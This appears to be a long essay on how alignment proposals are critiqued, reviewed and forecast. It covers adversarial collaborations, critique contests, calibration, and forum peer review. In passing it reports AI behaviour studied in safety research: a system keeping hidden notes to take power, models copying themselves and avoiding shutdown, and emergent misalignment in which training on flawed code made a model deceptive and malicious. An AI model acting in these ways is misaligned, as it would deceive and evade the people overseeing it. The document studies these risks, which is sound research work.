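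Alfour and Christiano still disagreed. Alfour feared that a model could be aligned by itself but become part of a larger system that wasn't. For example, a model might keep notes on the internet, where tools that examine its internal workings wouldn't find them. Christiano accepted that even a model with a pencil and paper can do kinds of thinking that don't happen inside the model alone, and that such a system could deliberately take power from everyone without representing this plan anywhere inside the model. He broadly agreed that interpretability and RLHF wouldn't help much with the risks Alfour described.

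But Christiano wanted to know which step would fail. The people and AI systems judging a plan are supposed to consider all its effects, including those on the alignment of later systems. If they would overlook these effects, he wanted Alfour to explain why. Alfour answered, in fairly general terms, that the consequences become harder to see as systems grow more complex.

The published summary records no change in either man's overall view, but it shows which part of the disagreement is worth investigating.

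### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

These exchanges were informal, and nobody measured the participants' beliefs before and after them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute took such measurements in an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the concerned participants, who were all experts. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, and two were experts on AI or related risks.

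Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for cruxes, mostly questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives these medians for the two groups:

| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
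| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same forecast at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Chance that AI causes severe harm to humanity in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The gap between the concerned group's and the sceptics' forecasts of catastrophe shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. But its final estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics', and many participants said the changes in their forecasts didn't come from arguments made during the project.

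The groups disagreed less than these forecasts suggest. Both expected powerful AI this century, and they gave fairly similar chances of severe harm (extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being) over a thousand years. They differed mainly on timing, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone. They also disagreed about how well society would respond.

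One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments rarely changed the sceptics' views, but a demonstration of such abilities would. The concerned group would be reassured if years of progress passed without one. But most of the strongest cruxes mattered to only one group. The concerned group's highest-ranked questions tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. A study that resolved one group's main uncertainty might therefore not change the other group's views.

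The institute expected even the better cruxes to produce little agreement. It estimated that answering one of the top questions in 2030 would close the gap by about 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points, or roughly 5%. It didn't find this very surprising, since people who knew of a single question that could settle most of their disagreement would probably disagree less already.

### Understanding without persuasion

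The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so it doubts that misunderstanding explains much of the gap. However, one reader noticed that the concerned group began its own summary with the point that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, and the sceptics left this out of their summary of that group's position. The omission matters because someone who holds that view starts by expecting disaster and looks for reasons it might not happen, while the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly.

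Readers drew different lessons from the lack of agreement. One argued that if a long argument about the future can't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't strong enough to justify much confidence. Another reader thought the concerned group had to rely on long arguments because it was predicting a break with history, while sceptics could point to the historical record. The first reader pointed out in reply that this explains why the arguments were long but doesn't make them more reliable.

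*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the version published in *Risk Analysis*, presents the project as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration. Those limits may be less severe for reviews of alignment proposals. The participants were forecasting the fate of humanity, which depends on hundreds of facts that nobody knows yet, but a reviewer can show an author a gap in a proof without changing the author's view of the future. The study is more relevant to judging whether a method would help with a problem that matters, because that often depends on the same long-range expectations that the participants couldn't agree on.

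A researcher can understand another school's case thoroughly, work on the problem it describes, and remain unconvinced by its conclusion. Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, guessed that he had spent about six months debating the field's basic disagreements. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he still rejects the view that AI systems will by default end up with catastrophically wrong goals. But he finds the arguments suggestive enough to make the danger plausible and to justify significant effort to prevent it.

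### How separate are the communities?

The argument that reviewers from different schools make different mistakes is strongest if they learned to think in different places, but researchers who disagree about alignment may still share much of their background. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and co-authors argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and advanced AI have merged into a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research, and prize competitions. In their account, the community's recruiting and research reinforce each other.

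If Ahmed and co-authors are right, reviewers from MIRI and DeepMind may be less independent than their disagreements suggest. They could argue about the sharp left turn while sharing assumptions that someone outside the community would question. Ahmed and co-authors describe the community's culture, but they don't measure how often its members make the same mistakes.

More distant reviewers could come from AI ethics, where researchers focus on present harms, such as discrimination by automated systems, and ask whose values a system serves. An ethics researcher reviewing debate might ask whom developers would choose as judges and whose views they would leave out.

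Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how rarely AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then labelled each paper and author as safety, ethics or mixed. They built a network linking co-authors who each had at least two papers, and found that 83.1% of collaborations in it were between people in the same category.

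That figure makes the division look sharper than some of their other results do. They classed 51% of the authors in the network as mixed, which means many of them had written something that touched on both subjects. They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, which they take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few very prolific collaborators, who would connect almost any two groups in the network.

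A better sign of separation is the share of safety-ethics researcher pairs linked by a short chain of co-authors. Roytburg and Miller could connect 16.9% of these pairs within five steps, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels, which is a real but moderate difference. They left out preprints and work outside the 12 conferences, so they missed the web forums where much alignment research appears. Co-authorship is also weak evidence of whether people read or criticise each other's work.

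Roytburg and Miller identify two arguments that keep the communities apart. Critics of AI safety argue that speculative catastrophes draw money and attention away from people whom AI systems are already harming. A safety researcher can't answer this objection by improving a method, because it is about which problems matter most. Engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague to tell them how to change a model. An ethics reviewer's comments may therefore be easier to use if they point to a particular choice, such as who rates the model's answers.

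Mainstream computer science isn't neutral either. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their publications. Academic reviewers could therefore have different blind spots, which they share with AI companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's problems by building their own institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

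### What outside review costs

Outside reviewers need time to learn what they are reviewing. Besides Dewey's 100 hours, Open Philanthropy's review took so much of MIRI's time that Open Philanthropy made the grant partly to compensate MIRI for it. The adversarial collaboration took roughly 1,200 hours of participants' time, if the averages were close to the medians. Any of these people could have spent that time on research.

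Some outsiders will still lack the background for detailed criticism. A participant in *Review AI Alignment posts* gave the example of an agent foundations researcher reviewing a paper on interpretability, but thought outsiders might catch certain errors more easily. In an earlier discussion of a similar plan, another researcher compared it to asking biologists which physics papers to publish. That researcher thought neither of the field's two main camps understood why the other's work might be useful, so their ratings of each other's work would be a poor guide to its usefulness and could mislead newcomers who trusted them.

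One participant in *Review AI Alignment posts* thought the stakes justified an extraordinary effort, perhaps having leading researchers spend six months solely on their basic disagreements. Another replied that people had already put substantial work into those disagreements. Long public dialogues between MIRI and its critics had changed the views of many readers, but not really those of the people arguing. Shah thought the main difficulty was finding approaches that would make progress, and that more hours wouldn't necessarily produce them.

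A review can be worthwhile even when the author rejects it, if readers and funders benefit more than authors do. The 2017 review of MIRI's work, for example, helped a funder that remained sceptical decide how much support to give. But the risk to newcomers is then also more serious, because the people most likely to change their minds are often the least able to tell when the reviewer is wrong.

Reviewers from a different school of thought can be more useful when they answer a narrower question. Someone who works on agent foundations may be a poor judge of an interpretability experiment's statistics but a good judge of whether its conclusion depends on the model's concepts staying the same as the model becomes more capable. The experimenters can check their own paper for that assumption, and they can agree that it is there without agreeing that the concepts are likely to change.

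## Does writing critiques improve a researcher's judgement?

Writing many critiques may make someone better at judging proposals, but only if they can find out which critiques were right. In most sciences, researchers learn this from experiments. Lauro Langosco, who has written about how to learn alignment research, thinks this feedback is mostly missing from work on AGI. Researchers therefore struggle to tell which ideas are promising and which parts of the problem are hardest.

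### Building and breaking a plan

Langosco suggests an exercise to approximate the missing feedback, using the two roles from Builder/Breaker. The learner writes a plausible story of how people might avoid extinction or losing control because of AGI, relying on policy as well as technology if they like. They then play the breaker against their own plan, fixing each flaw if they can and starting again with a new idea if they can't.

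His example is an oracle, an AI system that only makes predictions. The builder hopes it would be useful without being dangerous, since a system that doesn't act has no reason to turn against people. The breaker asks what its owners would do with it. If, six months later, a rival company finishes a system that does act, that system could cause the catastrophe the first company was careful to avoid.

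So the builder proposes that the oracle's owners ask it which research programmes would have catastrophic consequences, and what they could say to persuade the people involved to stop. The breaker might then ask how the owners would know that the oracle's answers were honest, which is the problem of ELK again.

Langosco admits that the first flaw in this example is rather obvious, and says a real round should go into more detail. He wants learners to rely on their own understanding of the plan and set aside the thought that smarter people disagree. He expects that after enough rounds they will notice the same difficulties recurring in different plans. He also thinks discussion with others is important, and ran an earlier version of the exercise as a workshop.

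One reader suggested that the breaker start by imagining how an ordinary person would get round the plan's safeguards. If that fails, the breaker can imagine someone who thinks ten times as fast, makes ten copies of themselves and writes code with superhuman accuracy. This makes it harder for the breaker to rely on vague powers that a superintelligent system might have. Computer security experts do something similar called threat modelling.

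The exercise lets a learner look for flaws in dozens of plans in the time it would take to test one research idea. But the learner, perhaps with some friends, also decides whether each flaw is real. Someone who wrongly believes that a system trained to predict can't have goals could make the same mistake in every round, and the pattern they noticed would partly reflect their own assumptions. Langosco says he is confident that the basic idea is useful, but he bases this on his own experience with it.

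### Writing before reading the experts

Vivek Hebbar set a more structured exercise. The learner picks an alignment proposal and a task for the AI system, then describes the training in as much detail as possible. Next, they go through Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" list to find the two or three arguments that matter most. Finally, they name the proposal's worst flaw and say what other proposals that flaw would rule out.

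One person who tried this chose to critique a plan to supervise an AI system by reading its written reasoning. The system's task was to solve ELK well enough that Christiano would find no fault with the solution. They concluded that the plan was doomed, along with every other specific proposal for training AGI they knew of.

That conclusion may be right, but someone who starts with Yudkowsky's arguments is likely to finish close to his opinion. Psychologists call it anchoring when the first figure or opinion people see pulls their own judgement towards it.

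In 2022, Yudkowsky and Soares were considering writing a response to OpenAI's plan for using AI to help with alignment. Their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger challenged readers to write down their own "unanchored thoughts" first, concentrating on whatever mattered most for decisions. The aim was to make a response from Yudkowsky and Soares unnecessary.

Learners who write their own critique before reading an expert's avoid anchoring on it. They can then compare the two critiques to see which flaws both found, and which only one of them found. A learner who reads the expert's critique first can't do this, because they no longer know what they would have noticed alone. Writing first doesn't remove older influences, though. Somebody who has read MIRI's work for years will probably think of MIRI's objections anyway.

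The challenge was also meant to test how much the field depended on two people. If twenty readers repeat an objection after reading Soares, Soares is still the only critic known to be able to find it. Readers who find it independently make it much less likely that the next flaw of that kind will be missed when Soares isn't available.

One commenter told Bensinger that MIRI's criticisms carried a lot of weight even when flawed, and that this discouraged less prominent people who disagreed. Bensinger favoured established researchers publishing rough thoughts, partly because others could then see their mistakes and decide how far to trust them. For a learner, an expert's rough reasoning may be more useful than a polished verdict because it shows where the expert was unsure.

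### A contest for critics

Learners can ask experts to mark their critiques. AI Plans, a website that collects alignment proposals and criticisms of them, has had experts mark critiques on a larger scale by running contests.

As of January 2024, the site had more than 100 plans and 150 critiques. Users voted on the critiques, which were labelled as strengths or vulnerabilities, and the site ranked the plans by a simple rule:

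plan's score = total score of its strengths − total score of its vulnerabilities

A plan with two strengths scoring 10 and 8 and one vulnerability scoring 12 would get 6 points (10 + 8 − 12), even if the vulnerability was fatal. Votes counted for more when they came from users whose contributions others had upvoted, so the ranking measured what popular contributors thought of a plan.

For its December 2023 contest, the site removed the critics' names before sending their entries to the judges. The judges were Soares, Ramana Kumar, Peter Park, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and an anonymous researcher at a major AI company. Not every judge scored every entry. Most gave separate scores out of 10 for accuracy and communication, while Soares usually gave a single rating.

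Third prize went to a critique of an OpenAI paper on weak-to-strong generalisation. In the paper's experiments, a small model labels data, and researchers train a larger model on the labels to see whether it can outperform the smaller one. They hope people could supervise systems more capable than themselves in a similar way. The critique praised the paper for avoiding exaggerated claims and for giving researchers a practical way to discard weak ideas. It also argued that the chess tests had little relevance, that the models' earlier training had probably included some of the test material, and that a technique for improving the results depended on a questionable assumption about what would be easy for the larger model to learn.

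| Judge | Accuracy | Communication | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | 9 | 9 | None published |
| Segerie | 7 | 7 | Shared the analysis, apart from minor points |
| Soares | 2 (single rating) | – | Wrong about chess, and missed the key objections |
| Anonymous judge | 4 | 6 | Far too pessimistic |

The published average of 6.286 gives all seven numbers equal weight, so Soares's opinion counts half as much as each other judge's. The judges' individual averages are 9, 7, 2 and 5, so counting each judge equally gives an overall average of 5.75.

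An entry's average also depended on who judged it. Two critiques of a paper about social rules made essentially the same objection, that the paper ignored agents who might follow trivial rules to hide more serious violations. The first averaged 5.8 and the second 4.33. Park had given the first one 9 and 5, but he declined to score the second because it cited a paper he had co-written. Without his scores, the first critique averages 5, which reduces the gap by more than half.

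The contest's second prize went to two people who had criticised their own proposal, in a critique Park called very comprehensive. This is not very surprising, since authors know where their proposal is weak, but it suggests that learners could start by critiquing a proposal of their own.

### Why the judges disagreed

Soares and the anonymous judge both gave the weak-to-strong critique low marks, but for nearly opposite reasons. Soares thought it was superficial because it didn't ask which of the hard problems the method might help with, or what would happen with much smarter systems. The anonymous judge thought the critics gave too little credit to the encouraging result that the larger model doesn't simply copy its teacher's errors. If the critics had been more pessimistic to satisfy Soares, the anonymous judge would probably have given them an even lower mark.

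A rival critique of the same paper warned that the larger model might give answers that match what its supervisor already believes, as the human simulator does in ELK. Segerie and the anonymous judge scored this critique below the winner, but Soares gave it a 3, one point more than the winner, because it at least attempted one of the deeper problems.

The judges disagreed even more about a critique of provably safe systems, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal to control AGI through mathematical proof. The critic argued that a proof covers only a simplified description of the world, which can differ from reality. For example, someone can disturb a computer's memory by exploiting physical effects that a description of the software leaves out. Segerie gave the critique 8.5 for accuracy and said it was good but could be more technical. Soares gave it 0. He thought the right objection was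 that no statement about a capable AGI program, even if proven, would convince people that the program was safe.

Soares's objection and the critic's claim could both be right, since proofs might fail to describe the real world and also be about the wrong thing. Segerie seems to have asked whether the critique was sound, while Soares asked whether it found the most important flaw, as he does in his hard-bits test. They disagreed largely because they used different standards. Some of the disagreement was probably also noise, because Soares said he had judged the critique "at a glance".

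Soares was also a much harsher marker than the others. His 14 published scores average 2.5, and none is above 5. It would help a learner who got a 3 from him to know that this was better than most of his marks.

### Better ways to use expert opinion

Separate scores can show what experts disagree about. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected 951 critiques of short arguments on subjects such as AI safety, ethics and politics. They wanted to study questions that have no available correct answer and no accepted method for finding one. They think experts can more easily agree on whether an argument is good than on which side is right.

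Their scores include the following, each from 0 to 1:

- Centrality: how important is the point under attack to the author's case?
- Strength: how successful is the attack on that point?
- Correctness: are the critique's own claims true?
- Clarity: is its meaning unambiguous after careful reading?

One of the arguments is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique the maximum score for centrality but almost zero for strength, because the premise is only about what somebody believes. A second critic says the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, since if all her beliefs are true, so are her beliefs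 about what people ought to do. The experts gave this critique overall scores between 0.95 and 1.

On this scale, Soares could have called the critique of provably safe systems correct but not central, and its writer would have learned more than from a zero. But experts don't always separate the qualities in the same way. Four of them rated a critique of an argument for approval voting, a system in which people can vote for several candidates. Their strength scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but the rater who gave the highest strength score also gave one of the lowest centrality scores, and all four overall scores fell between 0.27 and 0.35. Cooper and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying strength by centrality rather than using either alone. Cooper rated almost every critique in the collection, so anyone who used it for practice would be learning mainly from one person's judgement.

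A conversation can also show why two experts disagree. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton recruited ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and could change their scores. *TASTE* compares each researcher's preferences between two proposals with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion. Random choices would agree half the time.

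| Confidence of the person whose preferences were compared | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't make the researchers agree more with outsiders in general. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher was still very confident after talking to a colleague, and that result is based on 65 comparisons. Learners might reasonably take an opinion more seriously if they still hold it strongly after a discussion like this.

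Baig and colleagues also used an AI model to sort the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody didn't know about relevant earlier work. A learner can correct such mistakes by reading more carefully. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, which an experiment might settle. No experiment could settle the 21% that came from weighting or combining importance, novelty and the chance of success differently.

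### Scoring a forecast

An expert's verdict is still an opinion, so a learner may prefer to compare their judgement with what actually happens. To do this, they have to turn a criticism into a forecast. For example, "This method won't generalise" could become "I think there is a 20% chance that this method will beat ordinary training on the new test."

With enough forecasts, a learner can check their calibration, which is how well their confidence matches how often they are right. If they are well calibrated, about 80% of the things to which they give an 80% chance will happen. The Brier score is a common way to measure the quality of such forecasts. For N forecasts it is

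(1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

where p is the probability that somebody gave to an event, and y is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Emergent misalignment is a good example. Owain Evans, who directs the nonprofit TruthfulAI, explained the research in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI risk. His team took a well-behaved model and trained it further on code with hidden security flaws. The model became deceptive in other situations too, gave malicious advice and sometimes praised Nazis. This broad misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers removed the flaws from the code, and mostly disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for flawed code, for instance to use in a computer security class.

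Suppose two researchers had forecast these three results in advance:

| Training data | Did the model become broadly misaligned? | Researcher A's forecast | Researcher B's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code that the user hadn't asked for | Yes | 10% | 40% |
| The same kind of code without the flaws | No | 5% | 10% |
| Flawed code that the user had asked for | Mostly no | 5% | 20% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.27** | **0.14** |

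If the third result counts as a no, A's score is (0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05²)/3. Both researchers thought all three outcomes unlikely, so both were wrong once. But A was so confident about the first result that A would have scored slightly better by answering 50% every time. Three forecasts are far too few to show that B has better judgement.

Evans's team asked some people to predict the main result before telling them about it, in what he called "a little survey", and those people didn't expect it. Researchers had spent years looking for ways training might go wrong, but as far as Evans knew, nobody had described this one or made a theoretical argument that predicted it before his team found it.

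A learner also needs a sensible baseline for their score. For *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether training a certain model on certain data would make a particular bad behaviour more common. In their test set, the answer was yes about 22% of the time. Somebody who always said 22% would score about 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78), much better than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%, without being able to tell one dataset from another.

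A critic who rejects every proposal can still be well calibrated. If nine out of ten alignment proposals fail, a critic who gives each one a 10% chance of working will be well calibrated and get a Brier score of 0.09, but won't have helped anyone find the proposal that works.

### How well do experts predict research results?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested expert judgement directly in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways to make a model ignore its safety training. They described both methods without the results and asked experts which would do better on most of the tests in the original paper.

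The experts were 25 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. Five experts judged each of five topics, one of which was alignment. About two-thirds had published on their topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction. The majority vote of the five experts was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance.

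This is a poor result for people working in their own field, but it doesn't show that experts have no skill. With only 45 pairs, a group whose true accuracy was 60% could easily get this result, and Wen and colleagues deliberately chose a difficult set.

Wen and colleagues also looked at the expert who did best on each topic. Together, these five experts got 60.0% right, but the researchers picked them after seeing the answers, which makes them look better than they are. If five people guessed at random about nine pairs, the best of them would get around 69% right on average. The real experts' answers were probably more alike than random guesses, which would lower that figure, but the 60% is still not good evidence that anyone in the group had better judgement than the rest.

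One of the experts' mistakes was to trust complicated ideas too much. They often chose the more mathematical method when it was worse. A learner could discover this kind of bias by keeping a record of their predictions.

The results were partly predictable. Wen and colleagues trained an AI model on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners. Using a tool that searched for relevant papers, it got 77% of a larger set of 1,585 pairs right. It got 29 of the experts' 45 pairs right (64.4%), only two more than the best experts. Before the training, the model did little better than chance, even with the search tool. Past results do seem to contain information about which methods work, even if the experts hadn't absorbed it.

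Most alignment proposals would be harder to judge than these pairs. The experts only had to say which of two finished methods would score higher on known tests. A reviewer of an alignment plan may have to judge a method that nobody has fully specified, for use on a system that doesn't exist.

### Claims that nobody can check yet

Many of the most important critiques can't be scored this way. A worst-case counterexample isn't a prediction that a method will fail, so it remains valid even if someone uses the method successfully.

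Other critiques make predictions, but only about what would happen if developers used a plan on a very capable system. Developers may never do so, and if the critique is good, they will probably change the plan first, leaving the prediction untested. Researchers replaced the original debate protocol after Barnes and Christiano criticised it, so nobody will find out how badly it would have failed with a powerful model.

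A good outcome can be hard to interpret too. If a company's system causes no disaster, the training may have worked, or the company's monitoring may have prevented the harm. And no one would be alive to score a correct forecast of human extinction.

Even if a question is eventually answered, the answer may come too late to help a researcher learn. For example, a researcher who makes a forecast in 2026 about AI systems in 2040 can't use the result to improve their judgement until 2040.

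The person who did Hebbar's exercise wrote that they were 70% confident they wouldn't change their mind about the important parts of their view in the next three months. They could check that forecast quickly, and more easily than they could check whether their judgement had improved. But it would only measure how stable their opinion was, so a stubborn person would do very well even with poor judgement.

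Critics can do better by finding an earlier sign of the failure they expect. Soares, who expects a very capable system's concepts to become unreadable, could forecast how well tools for interpreting one model will work on its next few successors. If the tools kept working, that would count somewhat against his view, though he could reply that the sudden change hadn't happened yet. Researchers disagree about how much a near-term result should change someone's mind about later systems.

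### Agreeing with a mentor and being right

Testing a research idea properly often takes months, so researchers may learn only a few times a year whether they chose well. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Christopher Olah, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers in its review of MIRI, recommends two other sources of feedback. Researchers can list ideas, ask a mentor they respect to rate each one from 1 to 10, and discuss any disagreements. Olah calls this exercise a "cheap proxy" for testing the ideas. They can also watch for other people trying an idea they have had, and compare the results with what they expected.

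A mentor's ratings can be misleading if a learner treats agreement as the goal. Suppose a mentor is right about 70% of proposals, and three students judge the same proposals as good or bad:

| Student | Right | Agrees with the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the mentor | 70% | 100% |
| Judges independently, and is as good as the mentor | 70% | 58% |
| Is always right | 100% | 70% |

The second student agrees with the mentor 58% of the time, when both are right or both are wrong (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Ranking the students by their agreement with the mentor would put the copier first, the student who never makes a mistake well behind, and the independent student last. Yet someone who already had the mentor's opinion would find the independent student's far more useful than the copier's.

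*Research Taste Exercises* includes a warning from the machine learning researcher Christian Szegedy, who thinks he made most of his research errors when he listened to criticism from mentors he respected. Much of his best work began with ideas that everyone else had called useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns about survivorship bias, since researchers who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to give advice themselves. He also thinks many doctoral students would find it very hard to set their own direction from the start.

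A mentor's explanation is often more useful than the rating. If the mentor says a method will fail because the model can detect that it is being tested, the student can look for evidence of that. A rating of 3 out of 10 with no explanation can help the student predict the mentor's next rating, but not whether the method works.

### Does practice help?

Nobody appears to have shown that critiquing alignment proposals improves a researcher's judgement. Langosco and Olah each argue from experience for their own exercises. The AI Plans contest scored people's critiques once and didn't compare their judgement before and after. Baig and colleagues measured how a conversation affected the proposals under discussion, not how well the researchers judged new ones.

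Practice plausibly helps with some things. A learner who has worked through the oracle example will probably remember to ask what a safe system would be used for, and one who knows the human simulator can look for it in other plans. The essay *My research process* describes the intuition behind good research choices as developing slowly, through repeated exposure and feedback. But exposure without much feedback could make people more confident without making them more accurate. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study had plenty of experience with their topics but still did no better than chance on those 45 pairs.

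Researchers could test fairly easily whether writing critiques improves judgement, at least for experiments on current models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a collection of 11,488 pairs of research ideas with known winners, intended for training AI models. People could practise on these pairs too. One group would write a short critique of each idea before learning which one won, a second group would see the same ideas and results without writing anything, and both would then make predictions about new pairs. If the first group got better Brier scores, writing critiques would have improved their judgement of that kind of question. It would be harder to find out whether they had also become better at judging plans for much more capable systems.

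## How is peer review of alignment research organised?

The usefulness of a review depends partly on whether it reaches the author in time to improve the proposal and whether other people can read it. Alignment researchers get reviews through five main channels, each with a different weakness.

| Channel | Speed | Depth | Reviewers | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private comments on a draft | Days or weeks | Often detailed | People the author knows | Nothing |
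| Forum comments | Hours or days | Very uneven | Anyone who is interested | Everything |
| Machine learning conferences | Months, with fixed deadlines | Moderate, often rushed | Largely other authors at the conference | The decision, sometimes the reviews |
| Workshops | Weeks or months | Usually light | Often other participants | Usually just the paper |
| Traditional journals | Months or years | Can be thorough | Experts whom an editor recruits | Usually just the paper |

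The founders of the Alignment Forum said that two decades earlier they might have built a conference or a journal, but that an online forum could offer faster and more comprehensive peer review (quoted in Pablo, 2022, on the EA Forum).

Comments arrive quickly, but even a prominent post can go months without an independent check. In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord published *How Well Does RL Scale?*, which argued that one way of training AI models may be close to its limit. He based this on a chain of estimates from charts with partly hidden axes. The EA Forum drew more attention to it with a themed week in February 2026. But The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) reports that six months after publication, nobody had independently audited his numbers. The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, was still deciding whether to do so, because newer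 results had changed the question.

Assigning reviewers guarantees that somebody will read a paper, but the reviewers may not know the subject. ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, asked everyone who submitted a paper in 2024 to review two others, assigned at random, and people often had to review work outside their expertise. The organisers also found it hard to keep a consistent standard, and they needed more than eight months to publish nine papers. In *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), they called this delay "silly" and set a two-month limit for the next issue.

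### Three researchers try peer review on a forum

In February 2021, Adam Shimi asked readers of the Alignment Forum, in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, to suggest posts that deserved a thorough review. He was working with Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, and the three explain in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* that they wanted a better idea of what peer review for alignment would look like. They hoped to learn enough from authors' and readers' reactions to write guidelines for an official process.

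Shimi wanted better public feedback so that the forum could be his main source of comments, since it reached more researchers than he knew personally. But once he had posted something there, he felt awkward about also sending it to people who read the forum, so he had an incentive to collect private comments first and publish as late as possible.

The team's first subject was a post by Daniel Kokotajlo about how much computing power transformative AI would need. He asked what developers could achieve with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more computing power. *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"* argued that the post mattered mainly if developers could plausibly get that much power soon. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.)

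Kokotajlo replied that he neither assumed nor believed this. A forecast by Ajeya Cotra gave a 50% chance that a trillionfold increase would be enough. Kokotajlo thought anyone who raised this to 80% should usually also raise the chance that a much smaller increase would be enough. Shimi admitted that he had misread a key sentence, taking "by" a certain level of computing power to mean "at" that level. But he still rejected the inference, because knowing how to make something for a trillion dollars doesn't show that anyone could make it for a million.

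Another participant used two coins to explain when such an inference fails. A player scores 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if it lands tails and the second lands heads, and 3 if both land tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. If the second coin lands heads, a score of 3 is impossible, and scores of 1 and 2 have a 50% chance each because the coins are independent. Scaling up their original chances in proportion would wrongly give 67% and 33%. In the same way, evidence that a trillionfold increase is enough might not change the chance that a millionfold increase is enough. Kokotajlo said this made "a fair amount of sense", though he thought his own evidence was relevant to smaller increases.

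The public discussion corrected a mistake in the review and identified a narrower disagreement. But anyone who read the review without the comments would have misunderstood Kokotajlo's argument.

Jérémy Perret wrote the second review and warned that his perspective would probably bias it, even though his colleagues had approved it. It assessed a research agenda by Abram Demski on how machines could learn norms from people when no single piece of human feedback is fully reliable. Demski's main example was learning a language, but the review objected that language has no single standard of correct use, since journalism and fiction, for instance, follow different norms. It also recommended moving a technical section into a separate post, and noted that Demski hadn't argued in the agenda that his requirements were critical for safety, though he did so in a later post. The review still concluded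 that the agenda described a worthwhile set of open problems.

Two reviews are a small basis for general guidelines. When Oliver Habryka later invited reviews of posts from 2021, he was still looking for a proper process. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, he said he had hesitated to create anything official, partly because it is hard to agree on standards of quality in a field without settled foundations.

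### Should a review be public?

Shimi's call for posts also started an argument about whether the team should review work in public. One reader pointed out that academic peer review is usually private, and wanted the team to ask authors for permission. The reader said that even very accomplished researchers were already reluctant to post because they feared for their reputations. A public review on the forum could be worse than one on an academic website, the reader argued, because the author's friends would read it. The reader also worried that authors would stop sharing unfinished ideas.

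Shimi didn't think peer review should be private, and believed that anyone who posts research on an open forum would value a thoughtful review. But he agreed that reviewers should at least notify the author before publishing.

To protect unfinished work, John Wentworth suggested that readers tolerate rough ideas by default, but that authors who were confident in a result could invite people to try to destroy it. A post that survived would earn more trust. Wentworth offered several of his own posts and said that objections to their usefulness would count as well as errors in the proofs. Shimi also imagined an official review as something authors would request for polished work. The drawback is that authors who doubt their work or don't want it examined closely are unlikely to ask.

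### How often do two committees agree?

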